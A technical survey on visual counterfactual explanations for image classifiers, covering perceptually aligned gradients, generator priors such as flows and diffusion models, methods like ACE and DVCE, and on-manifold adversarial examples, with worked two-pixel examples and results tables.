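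In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) point out that aligning gradients with class-representative images had brought only small gains on TinyImageNet, a more varied dataset. They instead penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Their vision transformer was 51.6% accurate under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. Their method used about 60% as much computation as adversarial training. The network's gradients resembled the photographs, although the penalty applied only to the gradients' norm. In a separate experiment without this penalty, rewarding gradients concentrated on object edges also made a network considerably more robust.

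### Aligned gradients with little robustness

Recognisable features in a network's gradients don't prove that it withstands strong attacks. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of different sizes, including very small ones.

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
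|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The network trained with a budget of 1/255 lost no accuracy on unmodified images but classified fewer than one in twenty correctly under the stronger attack. Its gradients still followed the objects in the images. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed changes of 32/255, searches on the adversarially trained networks turned a cat into a dog and a truck into a car, while searches on a standard network produced noise. They judged these images by eye.

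A classifier can have an aligned gradient without being robust. Alignment depends on the gradient's direction, which is set by the ratio between its off-manifold and on-manifold parts, while robustness depends on its total length. For example, a two-pixel classifier with the gradient (10, 1) has an off-manifold share of only 1%, the same as B, but a change of only 0.1 raises its score by 1, the same as for A. It is therefore as easy to fool as A, although a larger step along its gradient would be a meaningful edit.

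Aggarwal and colleagues also used their networks to locate birds in photographs, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. A standard network succeeded on 60.4% of the images, while networks with three increasing training budgets succeeded on 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%. The network with the smallest budget did best, which fits the later finding that alignment peaks at moderate robustness.

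### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Recognisable gradients can also have nothing to do with a classifier's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. If someone adds the same function $h(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities stay the same:

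$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions and accuracy unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla h(x)$. For instance, if $h$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a picture of a zebra, a zebra would appear in the logit gradients for every photograph and every class.

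This trick doesn't affect a counterfactual search that raises the target's probability or uses the difference between two logits, because $h$ cancels. But a search that raises a single logit would start adding zebras to the image. The gradient of the loss is also unaffected, but Srinivas and Fleuret describe another way of changing it. Adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by 10.

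This raises a problem for part of the evidence from Srinivas and colleagues, who compared logit gradients with the diffusion model. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment summed the gradients of all ten logits. Predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so this sum captures only the part shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect predictions. They report that the results look the same for the predicted class alone, but a single logit also includes the shared part. Their sensitivity measurements don't have this problem, because there the classifier's output is defined as probabilities.

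Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look structured because a classifier contains an implicit model of its images, in which $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the density of class $i$. They trained CIFAR-100 networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real data or move it further away, and generated images by gradient ascent on the logits. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the images.

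| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit model closer to the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit model further from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network whose implicit density model was furthest from the data had the noisiest gradients, but it was more accurate than the network trained to match the data. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images even though it did not explicitly train the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain this at the time. Off-manifold robustness may explain it, because removing the off-manifold part of the gradient reduces the penalty with the least harm to classification.

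Adversarial training may make such tricks harder, since the attacks it trains against follow the gradient of the loss. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a gradient alignment term to keep a classifier's gradients stable and meaningful while they guide the correction of generated images.

### Sparse gradients and the size of class regions

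Newer theory explains another visible property of these gradients, which is that they are often close to zero over most of the image. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the attack budget shrinks to zero. In this limit, a close variant of adversarial training selects, from all the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises

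$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data and $[f]$ measures the complexity of the network. The L1 length appears because the worst L-infinity attack shifts a linear score in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. Penalising such a sum tends to set many entries to zero.

In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against even small L-infinity changes made gradients shorter and sparser with little loss of accuracy. Training against L2 changes did not increase Hoyer sparsity, a measure that compares the gradient's L1 and L2 norms. The theorem assumes that the data have positive density throughout the region it covers, so no direction there is off the manifold. It therefore explains why the gradients are sparse but not why they follow realistic images, which still requires an account like that of Srinivas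 and colleagues.

Tidier gradients have drawbacks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser and more stable when someone adds noise to the image, but finds that it can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct private training images from a classifier, work better when the classifier's loss gradients align with the manifold of the attacker's generative model.

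These results all concern gradients at or near realistic images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines gradients far from such images. It starts from random static, follows the gradient until a network is at least 90% confident in a class, and estimates how many dimensions the resulting images fill. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class fill about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the generated images filled fewer dimensions as robustness rose, but still about 250 for the most robust networks.

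A network with 71% accuracy under attack turned static into recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which it had the fewest dimensions (140, 133 and 80). One with 43% accuracy produced noise for every class. Yet a network from Aggarwal and colleagues with 4.5% accuracy under the same size of attack could make meaningful changes when the search began from a photograph. The gradients of a moderately robust classifier can thus help edit a realistic image even if they can't guide a search to one from a starting point far from any realistic image.

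## Restricting the search to realistic images with a generative model

Robust training changes the classifier, so the resulting counterfactuals describe a different model from the one already in use. A generator prior leaves the classifier as it is and restricts the images that the search may consider. The search no longer adjusts pixels. It adjusts the code $z$ that a generative model $g$ turns into an image, and the classifier scores that image:

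$$\max_{z} \; \log p_t(g(z)), \qquad \text{starting from a code with } g(z) \approx x$$

The search now considers only images that the generator produces. If these are all realistic, the search can't return a cat image covered in adversarial noise, even if that noise would fool the classifier.

### A gradient step in the space of codes

Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code is $J^\top \nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the usual gradient with respect to the pixels. A step of size $\lambda$ changes the code by $\lambda J^\top \nabla f$. Since a small change $\Delta z$ in the code changes the image by about $J \Delta z$, the image moves to

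$$g\left(z + \lambda J^\top \nabla f\right) \approx g(z) + \lambda \, J J^\top \nabla f$$

For a small step, gradient ascent on the generator's latent input moves the image by approximately $\lambda JJ^\top \nabla f$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian and $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Gradient ascent on the pixels would move the image by $\lambda \nabla f$, so the two searches differ only by the factor $JJ^\top$.

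This matrix removes some directions and rescales the others. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every change the generator can make, $J^\top v = 0$, and that part of the gradient disappears. If a unit change in the code moves the image by $\sigma$ in some direction, the matrix multiplies the gradient in that direction by $\sigma^2$. Suppose hair colour and background tint affect the score equally, but a unit change in the code changes the hair three times as much as the background. A step then changes the hair nine times as much. The edit therefore depends on both what the classifier responds to and what the generator varies easily.

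In the two-pixel example, where the second pixel of every realistic image is 0.5, an ideal generator is $g(z) = (z, 0.5)$. For classifier A, whose gradient is $(1, 10)$, the step becomes

$$JJ^\top \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the score by 1 now takes a change of length 1 instead of about 0.1, and this change turns the first pixel from black to white. Classifier A is as easy to fool as before, but this search can't find the perturbation that fools it. The search gives exactly the same result for classifier B, which has the gradient $(1, 0.1)$, so the counterfactual doesn't show the difference between the two classifiers.

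Real generators are not ideal. Suppose a second number in the code can slightly change the second pixel's value, so that $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, \, 0.5 + r z_2)$. For different values of $r$, the table shows the change that raises A's score by 1.

| $r$ | Change to the image | Length | Share of the score gain from the second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a pixel search) | (0.01, 0.099) | 0.1 | 99% |
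| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 0.001) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0 (ideal) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0% |

At $r = 0.1$, the generator moves the second pixel a tenth as easily as the first, but half the gain comes from the second pixel because the classifier is ten times as sensitive to it. The generator therefore has to be better when the classifier behaves worse away from realistic images.

### Counterfactuals from a normalizing flow

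Dombrowski and colleagues used this derivation to explain why their search produced visibly blond hair. Each code in their normalizing flow has as many numbers as the image, and every possible image has a code, so $JJ^\top$ can shrink a direction but never remove it completely.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which it shrinks enough. They assume that the data lie within a small thickness $\delta$ of a lower-dimensional surface, and that the flow fits the data well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the mismatch between two distributions) below some $\epsilon$ less than 1. This bound guarantees that more than a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the flow's images fall where real data do. The flow starts from codes that spread equally in all directions, so it must squeeze some of those directions to about the thickness $\delta$. As $\delta$ approaches 0, so do the factors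 in $JJ^\top$ for directions off the surface.

The theorem describes a limit and gives no bound for a particular set of photographs. Its condition is also hard to check, because training gives the divergence only up to a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effect directly in a toy example. The data lay on a helix in three-dimensional space, with the upper half in one class and the lower half in the other. Over 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches on the raw coordinates and 0.01 for searches on the flow's codes.

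In experiments with this method on images, handwritten fours became nines when the gap at the top closed into a loop, while the stroke width and slant stayed the same. When the target was "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), chest X-rays labelled healthy in the CheXpert collection became brighter in the middle, as if the heart had grown. The method also works for networks that output a number, such as one that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall. Raising that network's count made people appear at the edges of the picture or around dark areas.

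An earlier version of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues gives average L2 distances from the originals, measured both between the images and between their codes.

| Change of prediction | Pixels, adversarial | Pixels, counterfactual | Codes, adversarial | Codes, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, "4" to "9" | 2.5 | 4.8 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| CelebA, "not blond" to "blond" | 2.8 | 19.1 | 473.7 | 138.4 |
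| CheXpert, "healthy" to "cardiomegaly" | 1.6 | 13.7 | 355.5 | 64.9 |

The adversarial portraits are almost seven times as close to their originals as the counterfactuals are in pixel distance, but the counterfactuals are closer in code distance. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest image along the data manifold that reaches the desired confidence, so code distance is the relevant measure for them. However, the flow that supplies this distance also guided the search, so the distance isn't independent evidence of quality. The search doesn't explicitly minimise code distance, but only starts at the original and stops early. This kept the blond counterfactuals less than half as far from their originals, in pixels, as from other "not blond" portraits on average.

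They also compared three other methods on CelebA, using the same flow and classifier. Adding a penalty on the distance from the original, as Shalmali Joshi and colleagues had proposed, kept the images more similar, but the search was slower and the changes transferred less well to a separately trained classifier. The random search of Zhao, Dua and Singh took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded in only 438 of 500 runs. That method wasn't designed for this setting. A flow's code has far more numbers than a GAN's, which makes random search especially slow.

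Flows need a lot of memory because every layer must be as large as the image. For larger images, Dombrowski and colleagues used autoencoders and GANs, which have shorter codes. With a pretrained StyleGAN, a GAN known for detailed faces, they edited portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, though the classifier received them shrunk to 64 by 64. Their second theorem covers these models but requires that the generator can produce all the real data, which is a strong assumption for a GAN.

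### An attack through a diffusion model

The method of Jeanneret and colleagues, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations or ACE, keeps the search in pixel space and puts a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. It has two stages. The first is an ordinary attack, except that the classifier sees only a cleaned copy of the image:

1. Take the current image $x'$, which at the start is the original $x$, and add random noise $\varepsilon$ up to a chosen level $\tau$: $x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_\tau}\, \varepsilon$. The constant $\bar\alpha_\tau$ sets how much of the image remains.
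2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. The result is the cleaned image $F_\tau(x')$.
3. Compute the classifier's loss for the target class on the cleaned image, and add a penalty on the distance between $x'$ and $x$.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to $x'$, going back through all the denoising steps, and update $x'$ by projected gradient descent without a limit on the total change.
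5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, 50 times in all. Jeanneret and colleagues call the result a pre-explanation.

The second stage undoes changes that the prediction doesn't need:

6. Subtract the original from the pre-explanation and mark the areas of largest difference, with a margin around them. This is the mask.
7. Add noise to the pre-explanation and denoise it again. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

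The final image matches the original outside the mask and resembles the pre-explanation inside it. Without the second stage, denoising can alter a person's hairstyle when the goal is to change only the smile.

Jeanneret and colleagues describe the filter as making a fragile classifier robust without changing its weights. In the two-pixel example, this is literally true. Suppose the filter leaves the first pixel alone and shrinks any deviation of the second from 0.5 to 1% of its size. Then classifier A's score for the filtered image is

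$$x_1 + 10\left(0.5 + 0.01(x_2 - 0.5)\right) - 5.5 = x_1 + 0.1 x_2 - 0.55$$

which is exactly the score of classifier B. If the filter leaves 10% of the deviation, the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the smallest change that raises it by 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The unfiltered image then has an obvious flaw in its second pixel. Something similar may explain why Jeanneret and colleagues found unrealistic artefacts in their pre-explanations.

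The noise level has to be a compromise. More noise removes more of the adversarial pattern but also more of the picture, and could change the picture's class before the attack begins. The CelebA experiments used only 5 of 50 noise steps, a level chosen so that the filtered original looked like the original and got the same label.

### What ACE achieved

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on smiles and ages in CelebA and its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ, and on traffic scenes from BDD100k, where the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down. They compared it mainly with DiME, an earlier method by the same group.

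The usual FID score is misleading here because most of a counterfactual's pixels are copied from the original image. They therefore split the images into two sets, made counterfactuals from one and compared them with the other. They call the resulting score sFID (lower is better). They measured similarity to the original by comparing the two images' features in a separate network (1 means identical). The table gives ACE's results with an L1 distance penalty.

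| Task | sFID, DiME | sFID, ACE | Similarity, DiME | Similarity, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| CelebA, age | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 27.7 | 20.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 27.8 | 21.7 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| BDD100k, forward or slow down | 11.4 | 6.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

ACE flipped 99.9% of predictions on BDD100k, compared with 90.5% for DiME. DiME produced more varied counterfactuals when run repeatedly, partly because it also altered backgrounds. On CelebA-HQ, DiME scored better on a measure of how class probabilities change between the original and the counterfactual.

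An edit can score well on similarity and realism without making sense. In some traffic scenes, ACE changed the classifier's decision by adding traffic-light colours to buildings. These changes were so small that Jeanneret and colleagues had to enlarge parts of the pictures to show them, and changes that small barely affect a score averaged over a whole image.

ImageNet was harder. With an L2 penalty, ACE flipped 81% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses, 95% between cheetahs and cougars, and 97% between Egyptian and Persian cats. With an L1 penalty, the rate for zebras and sorrel horses fell to 47%. Some zebras turned brown and gained a background like a stable, so the classifier seems to use the setting as well as the animal. Jeanneret and colleagues say the field still lacks a suitable test for data this complex.

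### Other ways of steering a diffusion model

DiME starts from a noisy version of the photograph and uses the classifier's gradient to guide the denoising. The classifier was trained on clean images, so at each noise level DiME first has to finish the denoising to produce a clean image for the classifier, which makes the method slow. ACE is about 3.6 times as fast but still needs around 500 diffusion steps per image.

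*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* keeps ACE's general design but changes the direction of the attack. It first trains a small autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which are only associated with it. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. The attack follows two gradients at once, one towards the target class and the other penalising any change in the second classifier's output. This should prevent accidental edits, such as changing the shape of a traffic sign when only its content matters. But the paper acknowledges that the classifier under study may rely on spurious factors, and in that case the penalty suppresses the change that would expose the fault. For the classifier that recognises camels by the sand, the penalty would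 discourage adding sand.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed. It adds noise to the photograph once, up to a middle level, and makes all its edits at that level. A newer kind of generative model predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step, so the classifier can score each edit without a long denoising run. The gradient passes back through this prediction, so it is again multiplied by $J^\top$, where $J$ now describes how the clean image depends on the noisy one. One mask determines where edits may accumulate in the noisy image, and another determines which of them appear in the clean one. The search stops as soon as the target class's probability is high enough. On the CelebA smile task, FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals in about 6.4 minutes, three times as fast as the strongest recent competitor, MaskDiME, and with an eighth of the computation.

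DiME and FiRe both alter an image partway between noise and picture. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) argues that the result is then no longer guaranteed to stay on the manifold the generative model has learned, because the model might never have reached the altered state on its own. The search can then lower the loss while moving the image off the manifold. A penalty on the distance from the original counteracts this but also limits how far the search can go. Changing only the starting noise and letting the model run undisturbed keeps the result on the manifold, much as the search through a flow's codes does.

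### Realistic images that still fool the classifier

Even a perfect generator wouldn't rule out adversarial examples. Suppose people call a two-pixel image "light" when its first pixel is above 0.7, but the classifier switches at 0.5. A search that moves this pixel from 0.4 to 0.55 changes the prediction from "dark" to "light" without leaving the set of realistic images. People would still call the image dark, so the new label is wrong.

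Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for such images on purpose. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier gets wrong although its original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y, \qquad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

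The second condition is the difficult one, since nobody knows the true distribution for photographs. Stutz and colleagues dealt with it by training a separate generator for each class, a combination of a variational autoencoder and a GAN. A generator that has seen only eights should draw only eights, so if the classifier labels one of its images "3", the classifier is wrong. For each test image they computed the code $z$ with the encoder for its class, then looked for the change $\zeta$ that most increased the classifier's loss:

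$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\left(f(\text{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3$$

Here $\text{dec}$ is the decoder for that class. The gradient passes through the decoder, as in the search of Dombrowski and colleagues. The main difference is the range of images the generator can produce. A generator trained on all the digits can turn a 4 into a 9, so the same kind of search may produce a correctly labelled counterfactual. If the generator is limited to fours, the search can only produce a four that the classifier gets wrong.

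They used handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and faces (CelebA). They also built an artificial data set, FONTS, by rotating, shifting and stretching the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Since they had written the program that draws these letters, they knew the manifold exactly and could find the point on it closest to any image.

On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. The results on EMNIST were similar, although the manifold there had to be approximated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. On-manifold adversarial examples were clearly closer to the manifold and looked quite different from noise. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. They were also much harder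 to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed more of the image.

The results depend on the quality of the generators. One altered "A" had an irregular shape outside the true manifold, and the model's quality visibly limited the faces. A generator trained on one class can also draw an ambiguous shape, so training a separate generator for each class makes it likely, but not guaranteed, that the true label stays the same.

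Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on new images. They trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. Those that were more accurate on new images were also harder to fool with on-manifold examples, but the amount of training data had little effect on robustness to attacks that weren't restricted to the manifold. A generator prior can therefore keep a search from exploiting the classifier's weakness off the manifold, but it can't help with the mistakes the classifier makes on realistic images.

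Earlier in 2018, Zhao, Dua and Singh had looked for realistic adversarial examples with their random search through the codes of a GAN. They measured how far the code had to move and asked a small group of people to judge the results. Their generator covered all the classes, so the search did not ensure that the true label stayed the same. Dombrowski and colleagues regard the results as "effectively counterfactuals", because the images stay on the manifold and differ from the originals in meaningful ways. They add that for complex scenes the images changed so much that it was hard to tell which feature had mattered.

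Jeanneret and colleagues found classifier mistakes that can be shown without a generator. ACE's images suggested that their classifier associated frowns with age and high cheekbones with smiling. They photographed one person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the prediction from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when the person was not, and red make-up on the cheeks further raised the predicted probability of a smile. These mistakes lie on the manifold because the photographs show real faces. They also indicate what the classifier uses, though the evidence comes from very few people.

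### Missing images and poor reconstructions

A generator may be unable to produce some kinds of realistic images, a problem called missing modes. The search then cannot find changes that lead to those images, however strongly the classifier responds to them. For example, a generator that had never learned to draw watermarks could not have revealed that a classifier was using them to recognise Granny Smith apples.

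The search can also start from a slightly different picture, because autoencoders and GANs usually reproduce a photograph only approximately. In the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, a GAN failed to reproduce an arm in one portrait and altered a detailed background in another, and the counterfactuals changed the backgrounds further. Comparing a counterfactual with the photograph would show changes that have nothing to do with the classifier, so Dombrowski and colleagues computed their difference maps from the reconstruction. It also helps to check that the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the photograph, because a label change at this stage isn't a result of the search.

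Flows reproduce every photograph exactly but have trouble with gaps in the data. A flow stretches and bends a solid cloud of codes into the shape of the data without tearing it, so it can't make a true hole. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) shows this with three-dimensional data that have an empty region in the middle. The trained flow represented the hole poorly, and ordinary gradient steps in the space of codes could stray from the data. To address this, the paper measures the distance between codes by how much the generated data or the classifier's internal features change, and treats paths through regions with little data as longer.

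Even matching the distribution of images perfectly doesn't determine how to edit one of them. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that generators can have the same joint distribution of images and attributes but produce qualitatively different counterfactuals, because correlations don't determine what would happen if one attribute changed. For example, two generators might produce the same collection of portraits, but only one might turn a particular person's hair grey when editing their portrait to make them older. Both edited portraits would be realistic, so realism can't be used to choose between them.

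### Perturbations that survive denoising

A diffusion filter removes random noise, but ACE computes the attack's gradient through the filter, which favours changes that the filter preserves. Some of these may be meaningful edits, while others may be faint patterns that the diffusion model happens to reproduce.

Whether ACE's changes to an image work can depend on the details of the denoising filter. To save computation, the attack uses a shortened denoising process. When Jeanneret and colleagues passed the finished pre-explanations for smiles through the full process, the share with the target label fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. They had expected a drop because the attack had used the shortened version.

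*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) argues that methods such as ACE, DiME and the flow-based search have no protection against small irregularities in the classifier along the manifold. Its method, SCE, trains a smoother model to imitate the classifier and follows that model's gradient, but still uses the original classifier to check whether the prediction has changed. A pattern that exploits an accident in the original's weights is less likely to affect the smoother model, so the search is less likely to use it.

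*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) measures the problem by training another network from scratch to imitate the classifier's decisions. It counts a counterfactual as non-adversarial only if both networks assign it to the target class. The images are artificial, and each contains a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in 98% of the training images the background's brightness also matches the label. The table shows the share of counterfactuals for a ResNet-18 classifier that passed this test.

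| Method | Non-adversarial flips |
|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% |
| DiME | 6.0% |
| FastDiME, a faster version of DiME | 6.5% |
| Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE | 17.5% |
| SCE | 36.0% |

All the methods in the table use a diffusion model, but the best result is only 36%. The other counterfactuals weren't necessarily all disguised noise. A search also counts as a failure if it didn't flip the original classifier, or if the image is just past that classifier's decision boundary and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. ACE penalises large changes, which favours images close to the boundary and could account for part of its score. But an edit that clearly changed the brightness of the square or the background should usually have changed both networks' predictions, and none of ACE's edits did.

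## Whether a realistic counterfactual still explains the classifier

A generator that draws cats well can turn a dog into a convincing cat, and nearly every accurate classifier will label the result "cat". Suppose one classifier recognises cats by their ears and another by the texture of their fur. A generator that always draws the whole animal changes both predictions with the same picture. The picture shows what cats look like, but not which feature either classifier uses. A counterfactual image is informative about a classifier only to the extent that a classifier with a different rule would have led to a different image. Methods that rely on a strong generative model or a second classifier for realism can produce excellent images that fail this condition.

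### Steering a standard classifier with a robust one

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, from the group that developed RATIO, used both kinds of help in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). Their method, DVCE, makes counterfactuals for standard ImageNet classifiers. Its diffusion model learned from images without class labels, so features of the target class must come from a classifier. DVCE adds noise to a photograph up to the midpoint of a 200-step process, then removes it. At each removal step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image, and a gradient computed on this estimate moves the picture towards the target class. A second gradient keeps the L1 distance from the original small. DVCE scales both gradients to length 1 before weighting them, which let the researchers use the same settings for all images and classifiers.

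With the gradient of a standard classifier, this procedure changed hardly anything visible. DVCE therefore also computes the gradient $w$ of a robust classifier and brings it to within an angle $\alpha$ of the gradient $v$ of the classifier under study. If the two are already that close, $w$ stays as it is. Otherwise the method projects $w$ onto a cone around $v$:

$$u = \cos\alpha \, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\alpha \, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}, \qquad P(w) = \langle u, w \rangle \, u$$

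Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30°. Because DVCE rescales the result to length 1, the step normally points in the direction of $u$.

Suppose an image has three pixels. The first and third vary among realistic images, while the second is always 0.5. The classifier under study has the gradient $(1, 10, 0)$, so it uses the first pixel, ignores the third and is far too sensitive to the second. The robust classifier uses only the third pixel and has the gradient $(0, 0, 1)$. The two gradients are at right angles, so $w_\perp = w$ and

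$$u = 0.866 \times (0.0995,\ 0.995,\ 0) + 0.5 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.086,\ 0.862,\ 0.5)$$

The classifier under study accounts for three quarters of the squared length of this step, but most of that share is a change to the second pixel. No realistic image contains this change, so a diffusion model tends to undo it. If the model undoes it completely, a change of 0.086 remains in the first pixel and 0.5 in the third. The visible edit is then almost six times as large in the third pixel, which the classifier ignores, as in the first.

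(The formula also has a gap. Augustin and colleagues state that the projected step always raises the target's score, but if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, $\langle u, w \rangle$ is negative and the step lowers it. Such angles should be rare in a space with so many dimensions.)

Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50° and chose 30° to stay close to the classifier they wanted to explain. Features of the target class often failed to appear at angles up to 15°, but appeared in every example from 30° upward.

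"Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations" compares DVCE with the L1.5 search of Boreiko and colleagues and with an adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method. DVCE had the best FID (17.6, against 25.6 and 27.9). Twenty researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for the other two. They considered only 34.7% of DVCE's images realistic, compared with 52.2% for Blended Diffusion, which sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. All these measurements used a robust classifier, which doesn't need the cone projection, so they show that DVCE makes good pictures but not that its pictures explain a standard classifier.

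### How much the second classifier contributes

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) object in *Back to the Feature*, a paper on counterfactual videos, that DVCE's edits depend on the robust classifier as well as the one under study, so they may misrepresent how the studied classifier decides. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) had already measured how often this dependence could matter, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. While DVCE edited 100 images, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60° apart in about 97.7% of pairs, so the method almost always had to project.

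Large angles alone are weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost always close to perpendicular. Farid and colleagues provide stronger evidence by making a set of images twice, once with the projection and once with the robust classifier alone. The two versions looked much the same. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a similar result for retinal photographs. When the target was diabetic retinopathy, a standard classifier's gradients added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy eyes. Cone projection made the lesions visible, but the robust classifier alone did almost as well. The diffusion model could also remove lesions from diseased eyes, even when the standard classifier guided it.

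Augustin and colleagues combined three standard classifiers with three robust ones and found that changing the robust classifier altered the images about as little as rerunning the method with a new random seed. However, all three robust classifiers had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning, so they may have learned similar features.

The DVCE results for Granny Smith apples are better evidence that the classifier being explained has some influence. When DVCE explained the robust ResNet-50, the images contained the text-like marks that Boreiko and colleagues had traced to watermarks. The marks did not appear when it explained two standard classifiers, Swin and ConvNeXt, even though the projection used gradients from the same ResNet-50. So at least this fault of the robust classifier did not carry over into the explanations of the others.

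A stricter test replaces the trained classifier with one that has learned nothing. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran DVCE on an AlexNet with random weights and on several trained classifiers. They used 50 photographs from each of six classes and chose a similar target class for each, such as "leopard" for cheetahs. For each classifier, they counted how many of the altered images it assigned to the target class and how many the other trained classifiers did. The "others" columns give the lowest and highest share among those other classifiers.

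| Classifier under study | Itself, with projection | Others, with projection | Itself, no projection | Others, no projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

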